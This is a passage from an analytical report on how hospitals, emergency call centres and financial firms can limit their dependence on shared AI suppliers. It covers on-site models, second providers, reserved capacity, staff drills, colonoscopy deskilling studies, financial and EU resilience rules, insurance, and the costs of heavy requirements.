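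One way to include errors is to decide how many unanswered calls are as bad as one wrong answer. With a weight of ten, the 112 errors count as 1,120 unanswered calls, and the AI's capacity credit falls from 64 to 51. If the AI were wrong on 10% of calls, its credit at that weight would be zero, meaning the centre would do just as well without it. Choosing the weight is a moral and medical judgement that can't be settled by a drill, but leaving errors out is equivalent to choosing a weight of zero.

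Finally, crises are too rare to give precise results. If the centre has three crises a year, an AI that fails in 18% of crises would still have about a 5% chance of working throughout all 15 crises in five years. To show with 95% confidence that the AI fails in fewer than 1% of crises, the centre would need records of about 300 crises without a failure, which would take a century to collect. An average of 1,400 unanswered calls a year could also mean none in nine years and 14,000 in the tenth, and a short record would not reveal that pattern.

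Grid planners pool data from thousands of generators, and call centres could do the same. But a hundred centres using the same AI during the same heat wave provide closer to one observation than a hundred. Records from different regions, hazards and suppliers would be much more useful than a larger number of records from one place.

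## Ways to limit the dependence

Suppliers and data centre owners control several defences against correlated failure, such as staged release of updates, circuit breakers and ride-through settings. A hospital or call centre that buys AI needs defences of its own. The invented call centre, whose AI is down for 20% of crisis hours, leaves about 1,400 calls a year unanswered. One way to compare defences is by how many of those calls each would allow the centre to answer.

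Some AI tools are not worth protecting. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts financial firms' AI tools by how much a service depends on them and by what the firm could do if they failed. A firm can replace a "substitutable" tool with another product and a "degradable" one with something slower, such as manual work. It has no fallback for an "irreducible" one. A tool can change category without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a chatbot is degradable while contact-centre staff can take over from it, but becomes irreducible if managers cut those staff because the chatbot works so well.

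### Smaller models on site

A model that runs on the call centre's own computers does not need the outside network, the cloud region or the AI company. It can therefore keep working when any of these fails, or when a rush of other customers overloads them. It still depends on the building's power and cooling, and it may make the same mistakes as the main model, especially if its developer trained it to imitate a larger one.

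Some AI models can run on site with modest hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 GB and fits on the graphics card of a good desktop computer, while one with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB and needs a server full of specialised chips. Transcription is one of the easier jobs to bring on site, since the largest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that anyone can run, has only about 1.5 billion parameters.

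Suppose the call centre's on-site model can handle 40 calls an hour, compared with 100 for the main AI. If the on-site model always works when the main AI is down, unanswered calls fall from 1,400 to 700 a year. If the same heat or power cut also stops the on-site model for a quarter of the hours the main AI is down, they fall to about 880. The centre has to buy a computer to run the model, keep the model up to date and make sure staff can log in to it without the cloud.

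The case for on-site models rests mostly on engineering logic. During the London heat wave, the hospital trust's own systems stayed down far longer than the cloud companies' did, so an on-site model is safer as a backup to a cloud service than as a replacement.

### A second provider that is really separate

Buying from two AI companies makes a service less vulnerable to a failure at either one. In the call centre example, a second AI saves far fewer calls if half of the two systems' failures in a crisis have shared causes than if none do. Most of the work in adding a second supplier is therefore finding out what the two have in common.

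*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most companies building on AI models already keep backups with other providers, but it gives no figures. Those backups may rely on the same infrastructure as the main provider, as Claude and Grok both did in Memphis.

A buyer can ask each supplier to name its model, cloud region, login service and subcontractors, and to give notice before changing them. It can then test the answers by blocking every connection to the first supplier's systems for an hour and checking that the backup still works. The test can expose dependencies that the contracts leave out, but it would miss a shared dependency whose loss takes more than an hour to affect the backup.

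The payments company Form3 runs its services on several clouds at the same time, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). This is expensive, but a backup in daily use is much less likely to have unexpected problems than one used only in emergencies. AI backups also require extra testing. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so the buyer has to test both whenever either changes. A second provider also protects less against wrong answers than against outages, because different companies' models share many errors.

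### Reserved capacity for critical users

Reserved capacity protects against surges in demand. Telephone networks have offered something similar for decades. In the United States, government priority services help emergency workers' calls get through a congested network. AI companies sell guaranteed capacity to anyone who pays, so a shopping assistant can have priority over an ambulance service.

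If a call centre reserved a server all year at $20 an hour, it would pay about $175,000. If it were in crisis 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year, that would be $2,000 per crisis hour. Ten such centres could share the server for about $17,500 each. If their crises were independent, a centre in crisis would find another one needing the server less than 9% of the time. In a heat wave that affected all ten, it would almost always have to compete for the server.

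It would probably be cheaper for AI companies to handle emergency services' requests first and pause other work, such as training, when they arrive. This costs little until a crisis. But someone has to decide in advance who counts as critical, which the emergency orders for data centres never settled, and every customer has a reason to apply for priority. Priority also doesn't help if the provider is down.

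### Planned partial service

An organisation can also plan which AI functions to give up first. A hospital short of computing capacity could stop drafting clinical notes with AI and keep its sepsis alerts and the software that flags suspected bleeds on scans. If drafting notes makes up 80% of its AI requests, stopping it would cut the load to a fifth. If the hospital does this early enough, it can prevent a cascade by reducing the demand that is overloading its supplier.

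The London outage provides some evidence that an orderly shutdown helps. Staff at Guy's shut down much of the equipment in time, and the hospital recovered weeks before St Thomas'. The two sites had different equipment, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

The main difficulty is the design work. Engineers have to separate functions that often share the same software, and doctors have to agree on the order in which to drop them. They also need a rule for when to start dropping them. A threshold that is too sensitive removes useful tools on ordinary busy days, much as cautious battery settings disconnected Virginia's data centres from a working grid.

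### Staff, paper and drills

A fallback to people and paper works against every technical cause of failure, including a model that gives wrong answers. But the crisis itself can disrupt the fallback as well as the AI. A storm can keep dispatchers at home, much as the heat kept away some of the London trust's office staff.

Hiring permanent staff to replace the AI in rare crises is expensive. If a dispatcher can answer 10 calls an hour, the call centre needs eight more dispatchers on duty. Filling eight posts around the clock takes about 40 full-time employees, who would answer only 1,400 more calls a year. An on-call list is far cheaper, but it takes longer to bring people in, and some of them will be dealing with the same storm themselves.

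Studies of hospitals during computer outages show that written plans often fail in practice. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 safety reports from American hospitals and found 76 of incidents during an outage of the electronic health record. Nearly half involved laboratory orders or results. In 46% of the reports, staff either had no downtime procedure or did not follow it, and they carried it out successfully in only 28%. An outage that goes smoothly produces no safety report, so these figures make fallbacks look worse than they are.

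Harrison and colleagues (2019) avoided that bias by comparing about 4,000 patients whose operations overlapped with an outage of the medical records system to similar patients whose operations did not. Operations took about 10% longer during outages and hospital stays were about 4% longer, but deaths within 30 days did not clearly differ. Surgeons and anaesthetists were already watching these patients closely, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an outage in a crowded emergency department.

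The obvious remedy is to hold drills in which staff work without AI. If 500 clinicians each practise for an hour a month, the hospital gives up 6,000 hours of work a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs. Shelby argues that human oversight protects a service only if the people are employed, can still do the work without AI and practise it often enough. Drills test very little of this if they are held on a quiet afternoon with two days' notice. Running one during a night shift with a full waiting room tests much more, but it also puts patients at some risk, so a hospital would want extra staff present.

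### Whether people keep their skills

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

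The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found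 per colonoscopy did not change.

The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before doctors had the tool, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for it. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the patients or the pace of work had changed too.

In a reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. The Polish researchers answered that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

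In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for these effects in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

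| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over such a long period could hide a loss of skill.

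The Polish study is closer to an outage than the Norwegian one, because its doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would help a clinic that gives up AI permanently, but not one that loses it for four hours. An outage could even be harder than the Polish doctors' days without AI, because those doctors practised unaided every week.

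In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's main studies, further weakens the case for a lasting loss.

Lost capacity may matter more than lost skill. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a hospital cut its reading staff by 44%, the remaining staff could do only 56% of the readings during an outage. By comparison, the Polish doctors missed about a fifth of the patients they would once have caught, and AI may not have caused all of that decline. Emergency department scans, unlike screening scans, often can't wait until the AI is working again.

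### Financial rules on shared suppliers

Most of these measures cost money every year but help only rarely, so organisations may not adopt them unless required to. Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their IT contracts. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as IT under DORA, so these duties apply to it too.

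The registers let supervisors see dependencies that no single bank can. The EU's three financial supervisors used them to work out which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA's criteria include how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how easily customers could replace the supplier. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models. Supervisors can inspect the listed companies and make recommendations, and can fine a company that withholds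 information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury named the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports. Regulators can require these companies to test severe scenarios, assess themselves and report incidents to regulators and affected financial firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

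In January 2026 a parliamentary committee said that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the largest cloud companies were on the list, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other specialist AI developers were not. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models, but the regime covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system.

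Banks are responsible for AI models they cannot inspect. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulators assume a firm knows the risks of its tools and can control them. With AI, the developer or an intermediary company has much of that knowledge. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but place some duties on its suppliers.

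### What binds hospitals, freight firms and emergency services

Britain's new regime for critical third parties covers only the resilience of their services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A hospital may use the same cloud region as a bank, but the regime gives it no direct rights. The hospital benefits if the cloud company improves its cooling to satisfy the Bank of England, but not if the company improves only the incident reports it sends to banks.

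Outside finance, the EU relies mainly on two directives, which member states turn into national law. NIS2, the directive on network and information security, covers most medium-sized and large healthcare providers as well as cloud and data centre companies. They must manage risks from their suppliers, plan for business continuity and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. But hospitals do not file their contracts in a common register as banks do, so it is much harder for a supervisor to discover that 50 hospitals rely on one AI model.

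The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical threats such as floods and sabotage. EU member states had until July 2026 to name their critical entities, which must then assess their risks and prepare for them. The directive's main duties do not apply to digital infrastructure, which the EU left largely to NIS2. A hospital and its cloud supplier can therefore be preparing for the same heat wave under two laws, possibly with two authorities.

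Among freight carriers, NIS2 lists railways, airlines, shipping companies and courier services, but not ordinary road hauliers. Neither directive treats emergency call centres as a separate sector, and NIS2 exempts public bodies that work in public security or law enforcement. Some call centres may still be covered as part of a health service.

In the United States, hospitals that treat Medicare patients must hold two emergency exercises a year, but they can choose scenarios in which every computer works. The closest American precedent for requiring proof that backups are independent is a rule for telephone lines. After a storm in June 2012 disrupted service at 77 emergency call centres, the federal communications regulator required companies that carry 911 calls to certify each year that they had checked critical circuits for shared routes or reduced the risk in some other way. No equivalent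 certificate exists for the AI software that a call centre uses once the call arrives.

### Pressure and data from insurers

Insurers have their own reason to look for shared suppliers, because one event can cause claims on many policies at once, which they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI outage. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the outages are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a given year is less than 1 in 500. If all the firms depend on one provider and fail together, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

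Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for more than 80% of AI deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the cloud capacity those deployments use. They want insurers to record which models and clouds each customer uses, and to simulate outages as they already simulate hurricanes. They also propose a shared database of AI incidents. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which stands to gain from a larger market, but the data would also be useful to hospitals and regulators.

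Experience in medicine suggests that records of claims can help improve safety. American anaesthetists pooled records of malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to reduce deaths sharply. They admit that insurers have also helped customers hide damaging information, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure.

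Insurance may do little to reduce the risk of correlated failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from an AI provider's failure for now, because the combined claims could be too large. A hospital would then bear the loss itself, so it would have a reason to buy a backup, but its insurer would have no reason to check that backup. Policies that cover outages often start paying only after a waiting period of several hours. The September outages were mostly over in less than four hours, so they would have produced few claims and little data. Many public emergency services also bear their own losses instead of buying commercial insurance.

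### The case against heavy requirements

Backups cost money that hospitals could spend on nurses, and slow approval of AI tools can do more harm than the outages it is meant to prevent. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a trial with 795 patients at four Danish centres, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. With that difference, a hospital that does 2,000 colonoscopies a year would find adenomas in 250 more patients.

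If the AI is down 0.5% of the time, the hospital does ten of those colonoscopies without it and misses about one of the 250. If its doctors have also lost as much skill as the Polish study suggests, they miss adenomas in perhaps one more patient. A rule that delayed the tool for a year while the hospital arranged a second provider would lead doctors to miss adenomas in over a hundred times as many patients as the outages would. The tool's real benefit may be smaller, since the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI and most adenomas never become cancer, but it would have to be far smaller for the delay to do less harm than the outages.

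The tradeoff is different for an emergency line that needs its AI mainly in disasters. The AI's outages come in the same few hours when it is most useful, so delaying its adoption by a year does less harm and a failure does more. This is a good argument for strict rules on that service, but not on every AI tool in a hospital.

Backups can also cause failures. Suppose a service is down 0.5% of the time and has a perfect backup, but the software that switches between them breaks 0.1% of the time, blocking both. The backup still cuts downtime from 0.5% to 0.1%. But if the service was originally down only 0.05% of the time, the same backup would double its downtime to 0.1%.

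Heavy regulation may even increase market concentration. A large cloud company can spread the cost of tests and audits over millions of customers, while a small AI developer may decide that selling to hospitals isn't worth the trouble. Hospitals would then have fewer independent suppliers.

Less demanding rules avoid most of these problems. For example, suppliers could be required to tell their customers which model, cloud region and login service they use. This adds no equipment that could break, and a small company can do it as easily as a large one. But the list would also help attackers choose targets, so suppliers might share it only with customers and regulators.
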